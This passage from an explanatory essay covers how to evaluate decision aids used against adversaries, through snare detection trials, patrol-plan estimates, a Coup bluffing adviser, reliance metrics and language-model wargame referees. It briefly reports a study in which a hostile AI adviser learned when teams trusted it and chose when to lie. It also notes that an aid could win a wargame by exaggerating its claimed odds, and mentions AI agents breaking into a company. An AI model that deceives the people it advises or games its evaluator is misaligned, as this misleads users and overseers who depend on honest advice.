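| Ordinary ranger patrol | 19% |
| Rangers sent to a spot with many snares | 15% |
| Rangers accompanied by outside observers | 27% |
| Walking around two nested squares | 42% |
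| Walking in parallel lines | 45% |

The difference between searching in parallel lines and ordinary patrols was statistically significant. However, volunteers did the systematic searches, and they knew they were looking for imitation snares. The rangers on ordinary patrols were doing their routine duty and, for most of the study, did not know about the experiment. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the searchers' motivation rather than the pattern they walked.

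Similar experiments in Cambodia found equally low detection rates. *Experimental estimation of snare detectability for robust threat monitoring* (O'Kelly, Rowcliffe and colleagues, 2018) reports that seven teams hid 115 imitation snares across 22 plots of one square kilometre each. A line of connected snares counted as one. Two other teams then searched each plot independently. On average, a team found 20% of the snares overall, 15% in mixed forest and 26% in evergreen forest.

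A common way of estimating what searchers have missed would also have put the total here at less than half the true number of snares. The first teams found 21 snares and the second teams found 25, of which 11 were the same. The first teams had therefore found 44% of the second teams' snares. If they had also found 44% of all the snares, their 21 finds would imply a total of about 48, but there were really 115. The calculation assumes that every snare is equally easy to find. Both teams probably found the easy ones, since their routes tended to coincide along trails, and missed many of the rest. Nobody could have detected the error if the snares had not been planted.

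*Experimentally assessing the effect of search effort on snare detectability* (Ibbett, Milner-Gulland, Beale and co-authors, 2020) reports a larger experiment in the same reserve, with 886 snares in plots a quarter of the size. A searcher had an estimated 20% chance of finding any given snare in an hour, with a plausible range of 15% to 25%. Another half-hour would raise this by only about 10%. Habitat had no significant effect, so the difference between forests in the first experiment may not be general.

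An evaluator who knows the detection rate can estimate the number of snares from the number found. If patrols find 20 snares and the rate is 20%, there were about 100. At the ends of Ibbett and colleagues' range, the same finds would mean 80 or 133, so a modest fall in finds is weak evidence that poaching has declined. The rate also has to come from the kind of search in use. If an aid led rangers to walk in parallel lines, and the South African figures held, finds would more than double even if the number of snares stayed the same. The trials of PAWS also relied on what rangers found.

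Imitation snares stay where they are put, but poachers may start hiding snares away from the routes rangers have begun to use. Both Cambodian teams recruited local people with hunting experience to help choose realistic positions. In a longer trial, these people could study the new patrols and hide a fresh set of snares every few months, which would show whether the detection rate falls as poachers have time to learn.

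### Judging a plan that nobody has tried

Records cover only what an organisation has done, but it may want to know how a new plan would have fared. It can estimate this if the old plan was random and somebody kept a note of the probabilities. The evaluator gives more weight to days when the patrol did what the new plan would often do, and less weight to the others:

estimated loss = (1/n) Σ [new(dᵢ) / old(dᵢ)] · lossᵢ,

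where dᵢ is where the patrol went on the occasion of attack i, and new(dᵢ) and old(dᵢ) are the probabilities of that choice under the two plans.

Suppose the defender has been using the 5/7 plan and is considering "always South". Records from days when the patrol was at North get a weight of zero, and those from days at South get a weight of 1 ÷ (2/7) = 3.5. If 20% of attacks fall on North, then 2/7 × 0.2, or 5.7%, of the records show a loss of 10 with the patrol at South. Multiplying 0.057 by 10 and by 3.5 gives 2.0, the correct average loss for "always South" against this attacker.

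This estimate has a variance of 66 per record, compared with 16 for attacks in a direct trial of "always South", so the evaluator needs about four times as many records for the same precision. If the old plan had been "always South", the evaluator could not make this calculation for "always North" with any amount of data, because the records would include no days at North.

An evaluator who knows the rules of the game can do better by calculating what each plan would have lost to each recorded attack. Kim and Sandholm note that averaging over private cards, as is done in poker, is well suited to estimating how alternative strategies would have done. But the estimate may be biased if the evaluator has only partial information about the game.

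These calculations assume that the attacks would have been the same under the new plan. The weights correct for how often the patrol went to each site, but the attacks in the record are the attacker's response to the old plan. With 10,000 records, the estimate for "always South" would be 2.0 with a standard error of about 0.08, but the true figure would be 10 once the attacker noticed the change. More data of the same kind would reduce the standard error without moving the estimate closer to 10.

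The records can show whether the attacker sees where the patrol is on the day he attacks. The old plan placed the patrol at random, so an attacker who cannot see it should attack North equally often whether or not the patrol is there. If he attacks North mainly when it is unguarded, he is watching. But even an attacker who cannot see the patrol on the day may learn about a change of plan over several weeks, and the old records cannot show how he would respond.

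A small trial can show whether the attacker reacts to a change in the defender's strategy. The defender could reduce the chance of guarding North from 5/7 to 0.6 and see whether more attacks fall there. The expected loss would be at most 4 per attack. A strong reaction would show up quickly, because if the attacker still struck North only 20% of the time, three strikes in a row there would happen less than 1% of the time. A lack of reaction is weaker evidence, because the attacker may not have noticed the change yet or may be waiting for a larger one.

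### An adviser for a bluffing game

An aid for the card game Coup shows what can happen when evaluators score advice on recorded decisions. Each player has two hidden role cards, such as Duke or Assassin, and may claim any role to use its power. Any other player can challenge the claim, and whoever is wrong loses a card. *CoupVisor* (Huynh, 2026) describes the aid, which estimates the probability that a claim is true and recommends a challenge when that probability falls below a threshold.

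If catching a bluff gains G and wrongly challenging a true claim loses L, a challenge is worthwhile when the probability that the claim is true is below G / (G + L). The adviser's usual threshold of 0.25 is right if a wrong challenge loses three times as much as a correct one gains.

Huynh tested it in 500 simulated games, half against mostly aggressive opponents and half against mostly honest ones. Challenge F1 combines the share of recommended challenges that were right with the share of bluffs that the adviser would have challenged. Outcome accuracy is the share of recommendations, including those not to challenge, that turned out better in hindsight.

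| | Challenge F1 | Outcome accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser, mostly aggressive opponents | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Adviser, mostly honest opponents | 0.28 | 0.58 |
| Adviser, all games | 0.42 | 0.57 |
| Never challenging, all games | 0 | 0.82 |

The adviser's F1 score is twice as high against aggressive players, but it may not have been any better at telling their bluffs from true claims. Huynh examined 2,670 challenged claims and found that the adviser had recommended challenging 942 true ones and had let 96 bluffs pass. The accuracy of never challenging implies that about 18% of claims were bluffs. These figures suggest that the adviser caught roughly 80% of bluffs and wrongly recommended challenging 43% of true claims. An adviser with those rates would have an F1 of 0.57 if 30% of claims were bluffs and 0.28 if 10% were. A difference in how often the opponents bluffed could therefore account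 for the entire gap in F1.

Outcome accuracy does not settle the matter either, since a player who never challenges anyone gets the best score, 0.82. Huynh warns against concluding that challenging is harmful. The simulated opponents followed scripts and mostly told the truth. Real opponents who realised that nobody would challenge them could bluff on every turn, and the score would collapse. Scoring that policy on these games again judges a new plan by how opponents responded to a different one. It also leaves out deterrence, the part of a challenge's value that comes from discouraging later bluffs.

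The record of outcomes does clearly show that the adviser gave poor advice about when to challenge claims. By the same arithmetic, about 70% of the claims it recommended challenging were true, although its thresholds mostly allowed a challenge only when it rated a claim unlikely. In two of the failures Huynh lists, it gave a true claim a probability below 10⁻³³. Huynh traces this to repeated claims, each of which multiplied the earlier estimates, with no limit on how extreme they could become. Bad luck in a few games could not explain so large a gap between stated probabilities and results. Huynh has since changed some of the settings but has not yet repeated the test.

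Another part of the study trained players on the recorded games by rewarding them for choosing the same action as the eventual winner. A learning method that had done badly under a different reward came first under this one. But players can make poor moves and still win, so this reward builds outcome bias into the training, and a player can learn to match past winners' choices without learning to win.

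Evaluators should judge the adviser by the share of games won by players who follow its advice, compared with players who do not, against opponents who have had time to learn how it challenges. F1 is useful for finding faults if the evaluator also reports how often opponents bluffed. For a fraud investigator or a customs officer, the equivalent measure is the total loss, including the cost of needless inspections and the losses from frauds that nobody detected at the time.

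## Should the aid be judged alone or together with its users?

Counting the games people win with an aid measures the aid and its users together. If the users lose, the aid may have given bad advice, or they may have ignored good advice. Some evaluators therefore prefer to score the aid's recommendations without the users. Scoring recommendations is quick, while a trial with people takes weeks and its result depends on who takes part. The maker of an aid can also do little about users who misuse it.

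Evaluators who favour judging the aid together with its users argue that an organisation gains or loses by what it does, whatever its software proposed. In the patrol game, suppose the aid recommends the 5/7 plan and draws a site each day. The commander dislikes leaving North, the more valuable site, unguarded, so he overrides half of the draws that send the patrol South. The patrol then guards North six days in seven, and an attacker who has watched it strikes South, for an average loss of 3.43. The commander's overrides raise the plan's exploitability from 0 to 0.57, and testing the aid alone could not reveal this weakness.

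### Relying too much and relying at the wrong times

Researchers have traditionally counted reliance errors case by case. They usually define over-reliance as accepting a wrong recommendation and under-reliance as rejecting a right one (*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, 2024). This creates outcome bias, because sensible trust in a usually reliable aid counts as an error whenever the aid is wrong.

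Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* that the definition can also lead to contradictions. When people with an aid do better than people alone but worse than the aid alone, they seem to have relied on it too little. Yet researchers who counted the errors in such experiments found that most of the loss came from accepting wrong recommendations, which the definition calls over-reliance.

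Guo and colleagues define reliance without asking who was right:

reliance = P(the user's final choice is the aid's | the aid and the user first disagreed).

They then compare the user with an ideal one who has the same information and knows how reliable each source is in each kind of case. Suppose the aid and the commander disagree about where each of 100 attacks will fall, and exactly one of them is right each time. Sixty of the attacks come in clear weather, when the aid is right 80% of the time. Forty come in fog, when its cameras work badly and it is right 30% of the time. The commander follows the aid in 80 of the 100 cases, without taking the weather into account.

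| Way of deciding | Symbol | Attacks stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Always follow the aid, the better of the two sources | R₀ | 60 |
| Follow the aid in clear weather and the commander in fog | R | 76 |
| Best possible result when following the aid 80 times | Rₘ | 68 |
| What the commander does | B | 56 |

The third row belongs to an ideal user who has to follow the aid exactly as often as the commander does. He follows it in all 60 clear cases and in 20 of the foggy ones. The total shortfall then splits into two parts, each measured against R − R₀, the most that anyone could gain by combining the two sources:

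reliance loss = (R − Rₘ) / (R − R₀) = 8/16 = 0.5,

discrimination loss = (Rₘ − B) / (R − R₀) = 12/16 = 0.75.

The commander loses the first part by following the aid too often, and the second by following it in the wrong cases. Teaching him to follow it less often would make him worse unless he also learned when it fails. Under the traditional count, he accepts 32 wrong recommendations and rejects 12 right ones, which makes it look as if he mainly needs to trust the aid less. But a second commander who follows the aid exactly 60 times, the ideal number, and also ignores the weather stops only 52 attacks. His reliance loss is zero and his discrimination loss is 1.5.

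Guo and colleagues applied the measure to three published experiments. In one, people answered law-school admission questions with an aid about as accurate as they were. The researchers who ran it suspected that explanations had not helped because they made people rely on the aid too much. People did follow the aid more often than an ideal user would, but nearly all of the loss came from accepting its advice on the wrong questions. In another experiment, on spotting fake hotel reviews, the aid was so much better than the participants that even an ideal user would have gained almost nothing from their opinions. That experiment could hardly have shown people and the aid beating the aid alone, whatever explanations the researchers tried.

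To use the measure, the evaluator has to record each user's opinion before the user sees the advice, and estimate what an ideal user could have known. This estimate is difficult when no two cases are alike, as with written reviews. Guo and colleagues' main calculation assumes that the observed answer to each case could be known from its text. This probably overstates the discrimination loss, but they report the same conclusions from a more cautious estimate.

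### When the more accurate aid gives worse decisions

An evaluator who ranks aids by accuracy assumes that a better aid leads to better decisions. That assumption can fail if a new aid improves on cases the user already handled well. Suppose there are another 100 attacks, 60 in clear weather and 40 in fog, and this time all of them are counted, including those on which the aid and the commander agree. On his own, the commander is right 50% of the time in clear weather and 80% in fog, because he knows the ground. The old aid is right 90% of the time in clear weather and 40% in fog. The new aid is right 80% of the time in clear weather and 75% in fog.

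| | Old aid | New aid |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks stopped by always following the aid | 70 | 78 |
| Attacks stopped by following the aid except in fog | 86 | 80 |

The new aid is more accurate overall, but a commander who knows when to ignore it does worse with it. He ignores its recommendations in fog, so the improvement there does not help him, and the new aid helps him less in clear weather, when he relies on it. A commander who follows every recommendation does better with the new aid, so a buyer cannot choose between the old and new aids from accuracy scores alone.

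If the attacker could choose the weather, he would strike only in fog against the second kind of commander with the old aid, and the defence would stop 80% of attacks instead of 86%. With the new aid it stops 80% in any weather, so the old aid's advantage disappears. In fog, that 80% also depends entirely on the commander's own judgement, which the attacker may find ways to mislead.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* argues that standard benchmarks measure the value of an aid's output by itself, but the relevant measure is its value when combined with the person's knowledge.

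 Like that 2026 paper, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, start from an ideal user. They measure what an aid adds as

added value = R(person's decision and aid's prediction) − R(person's decision alone),

where R is the best average payoff anyone could get from the information in brackets. If the aid only repeats what the person already knew, the added value is zero, however accurate it is.

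The researchers tested whether an aid's added value predicts real results by asking 421 people online to price houses in Ames, Iowa. Each person priced 12 houses alone and then revised the prices after seeing an aid's estimates. The researchers disguised two of the six facts about each house so that people could not easily interpret them. One aid used all six facts, with noise added to make it less accurate. The other used only the four that people understood. Both aids had an average error of about 14%, but the first had roughly twice the added value.

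The first aid reduced people's errors by 6.24 percentage points and the second by 5.96, a small difference given the uncertainty in both figures. The difference grew when the screen also highlighted the facts that gave people new information, with reductions of 6.94 and 5.31 points. Guo and colleagues built the missing information into the task, so the experiment shows that added value can matter, but not how often it does with real aids. Their analysis of another team's data on faked videos suggests that people can fail to use much of that value. The aid's predictions held about 65% of the available information value, and the decisions people made after seeing them held about 30%.

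### What people and AI achieve together

The largest collections of evidence on joint decisions come from one group. In 2024, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined 370 results from 106 experiments, mostly with older kinds of AI. People with AI did better than people alone, but on average worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI. *Confirmation bias* (2025), summarising the study, reports that the losses came in decision tasks, while content-creation tasks showed gains. The combination usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better than the people, but it beat both when the people were better. The overall shortfall did not appear in the experiments from 2022 and 2023 taken separately.

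For *AutoAnalysis* (2026), the same three researchers had AI agents find, read and combine 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI. The paper reports Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores.

| | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| People with AI, compared with people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| People with AI, compared with the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

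The second row for 2026 uses only 171 results, because fewer than one in eleven included a test of the AI alone. Most of these experiments therefore can't show whether the people added anything to the AI. Comparing a combination with the better of two measured scores may also slightly exaggerate the shortfall, since the better score is more likely to have been raised by chance.

Human-AI combinations did relatively well when people and AI handled different parts of a task, but Vaccaro and colleagues warn that other features of those experiments may explain this. Results varied greatly between studies, and the researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage of the automated work. They also left out rule-based aids and simple predictive models, so the average provides little evidence about a patrol scheduler such as ARMOR.

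These averages partly support both sides of the dispute. If users often make a good aid's results worse, its solo score overstates the results an organisation will get. But a joint score by itself would not show that the organisation might do better by letting the aid decide, so an evaluator needs to score the people alone, the aid alone and the two together.

### When an opponent is present

Few of these experiments include an opponent trying to make the decision go wrong. In *Bounded Reasoning* (Aref, Wei and Mandayam, 2026), 80 software and IT workers each defended a simulated network of six nodes. In each of 40 rounds, the worker chose one node to protect while a program that learned from its own results chose one to attack. All the workers saw the payoffs and the attacker's past moves. Half also saw forecasts based on a model of the attacker, but no recommended action.

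The forecasts made no reliable difference. Workers who saw them protected 85.9% of the data by value, compared with 85.3% for those who did not, and the 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.6 to 1.9 percentage points. The experiment could reliably detect only a fairly large effect, and workers chose which version to play, so the groups may have differed from the start.

Scores also cannot differ much between defenders, because the attacker can compromise only one node a round. If all six nodes were equally valuable, a defender who never stopped an attack would score 83% and one who guessed at random would score 86%. These figures are only a rough guide because the real nodes had different values. The attacker also moved at random about two-thirds of the time in the first ten rounds and 8% of the time in the last ten, so an average over all 40 rounds mostly measures defence against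 an opponent who has not yet learned to play.

Unlike the automated defenders, the workers were more likely to protect the same node again after stopping an attack than after failing to stop one. They repeated their choice 27% to 36% of the time after a success, depending on the version, but only 8% to 13% of the time after a failure, which is below the 17% expected from guessing. An opponent who noticed this could predict which node they were unlikely to protect next. An evaluator who tested only the forecasts would miss this weakness, because it comes from how people respond to success and failure.

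Users can also protect an organisation from a flawed aid. *Position* (2025), a paper on attacks against people who work with AI, argues that an attack succeeds only if it fools the aid and the wrong advice becomes the final decision. An analysis that leaves out the user's checks will overstate the damage. The officers in Los Angeles who left unproductive patrol locations were checking the aid in this way. But such checks don't always work. In *Learning to Lie*, Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues (2025) studied 25 teams of students playing a trivia game and found that a hostile AI adviser could harm the teams by learning when they trusted it and choosing when to lie.

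### What a simulated crisis can validate

Military planners cannot try out advice in a real crisis, so they use wargames, in which people or programs play the sides and a referee decides what each move achieves. Researchers have begun to use language models as players. In 2024, Rivera and colleagues studied the risk that models would escalate military and diplomatic crises, and Lamparth and colleagues compared models with human experts.

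A wargame can show what players choose with a given brief and whether an aid changes those choices. If the organisers randomly assign staff to work with or without the aid, the difference between the groups is good evidence of its influence in that scenario. The game can also expose practical problems, such as advice that arrives too late to use. It provides much weaker evidence that a choice was wise, because a referee rather than a real adversary decides how the move turns out. For example, a player who stands firm may win because the referee believes that firmness works.

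The referee is now often a language model too. *Thumb on the scale* (Epstein, 2026) measured how much the referee's rules affect the results. Epstein founded The Long Game Project, a consultancy that runs wargames and could profit from wider use of the methods the paper discusses. The experiment used the consultancy's own games, and the October preprint has not been peer reviewed.

The material was 378 scripted actions from nine games about the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. For each action, the player states its chance of success, the referee turns this into a target number, and a twenty-sided die settles the matter. Epstein kept every action and every die roll the same and changed only the method of refereeing:

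- Under the rigid method, a rulebook sets the target from the player's stated odds and arguments.
- Under the semi-rigid method, a model starts from the rulebook's number and may adjust it.
- Under the free method, a model sets the target itself.
- Under the panel method, four models each give a view, and the median decides.

In one case, a player claimed a 60% chance of success and the die showed 10. The rulebook set a target of 9 and added 2 to the roll, so the action succeeded. A model using the free method set the target at 12 and added nothing, so the action failed on the same roll.

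Epstein then had two models repeat their own rulings. A second run changed 3% to 6% of outcomes under the semi-rigid method and 14% to 16% under the free method. Switching models changed only about 3 percentage points more of the outcomes than repeating the same model did, and nine games are too few to be sure of even that difference. The referee's degree of freedom therefore affected outcomes more than the choice of model did.

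The total number of successes would not have revealed the problem. The panel changed 40 of the rulebook's 378 outcomes, 24 from failure to success and 16 from success to failure, so the total rose by only 8. Disagreement within the panel did not show which rulings were likely to change either. The models could say they were unsure, but they never did so in 1,511 rulings.

This matters when a conclusion depends on a few rulings. One published finding from the games, that a new generation of agents resumed its predecessors' work, rested on 15 rulings. It held in six of the nine games under the rulebook and in all nine under the panel, and the result changed every time a model repeated its rulings. Another finding rested on 190 rulings and held in all nine games under every method, although in one repeat it held in only eight.

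Suppose an organisation uses such a referee to test an aid. Staff with the aid succeed in 32 of 42 actions, and staff without it succeed in 29 of 42. A second run under the free method would change about six outcomes in each group, so the aided group's lead of three successes could easily disappear or double.

Epstein stresses that a consistent referee is not necessarily correct, because nobody knows the right answer for any of these actions. The rulebook is perfectly consistent, but it relies on the players' claims without checking them. A player who claims a 90% chance instead of 60% lowers the target from 9 to 3, so an aid that learned to win under this rulebook could do so by exaggerating. When a model is the referee, people can also change its decisions by arguing with it.

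Official handbooks already recommend some safeguards for refereeing wargames. According to Epstein, the UK Ministry of Defence's handbook on influence wargaming (2023) says referees should give their reasons and their confidence in each outcome, and organisers should compare several methods of refereeing, rotate the referees and have someone challenge the rulings. The German armed forces' handbook (2024) says rulings should be quick, consistent and open to the players. In a wargame that tests people and an aid together, the organisers could also have the same actions ruled on twice and publish the number of rulings behind each conclusion, as Epstein recommends.

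### Why users' approval is a poor measure

Asking users whether an aid helped is easier than running any of these tests, but users may approve of an aid because it argued well, even when its advice was wrong. Hackenburg and colleagues reported in June 2026 that AI systems out-persuade expert humans.

Persuasion could also make decisions worse while raising both approval and reliance. In the earlier example, the commander who ignored the old aid in fog stopped 86 attacks. If the aid persuaded him to follow it every time, his reliance, in Guo and colleagues' terms, would rise to 100%, but he would stop only 70 attacks, the same as the aid alone. He might still report more confidence in the aid than before.

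An evaluator can test whether an aid's arguments help users judge its advice by giving some users only the recommendation and others the recommendation with the arguments. The test should include some advice that is known to be wrong. If the arguments make users accept right and wrong advice more often by the same amount, they persuade users without helping them tell right advice from wrong. Useful arguments would make users accept right advice more often and wrong advice less often.

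An organisation can still learn from users' approval whether people are likely to use the aid at all, and experienced users may notice faults that a test has missed. Their specific complaints are probably more informative than their overall ratings.

### A trial of people, aids and opponents

The two sides disagree about whether the aid that scores best alone will also lead its users to the best decisions. A trial could test this with several aids for the same task, such as choosing which payments to investigate in a mock payment system. The organisers would first rank the aids on their recommendations alone, tested against opponents paid to get fraudulent payments through. They would then randomly assign investigators to work with one of the aids or without any, and have each investigator record an opinion before seeing any advice.

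The opponents would need time to practise against each aid alone and, separately, against the investigators using it. Otherwise the trial would miss weaknesses like the commander's overrides, which appear only when a person carries out the plan. The organisers would also replace a small random share of the recommendations with wrong ones, some with persuasive arguments. They would score each group by its total losses, including the cost of needless investigations.

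Aref and colleagues estimate that detecting a modest effect of 0.3 standard deviations takes about 175 people per group. Comparing two aids and a group without one would therefore need about 525 investigators, and each further aid would add 175. If the aids ranked the same when tested alone as they did by their groups' losses, for both experienced and new investigators, organisations could rely on testing the aids alone, which is cheaper. If the rankings differed after the opponents had practised, a buyer would have to test each aid with the people who will use it.
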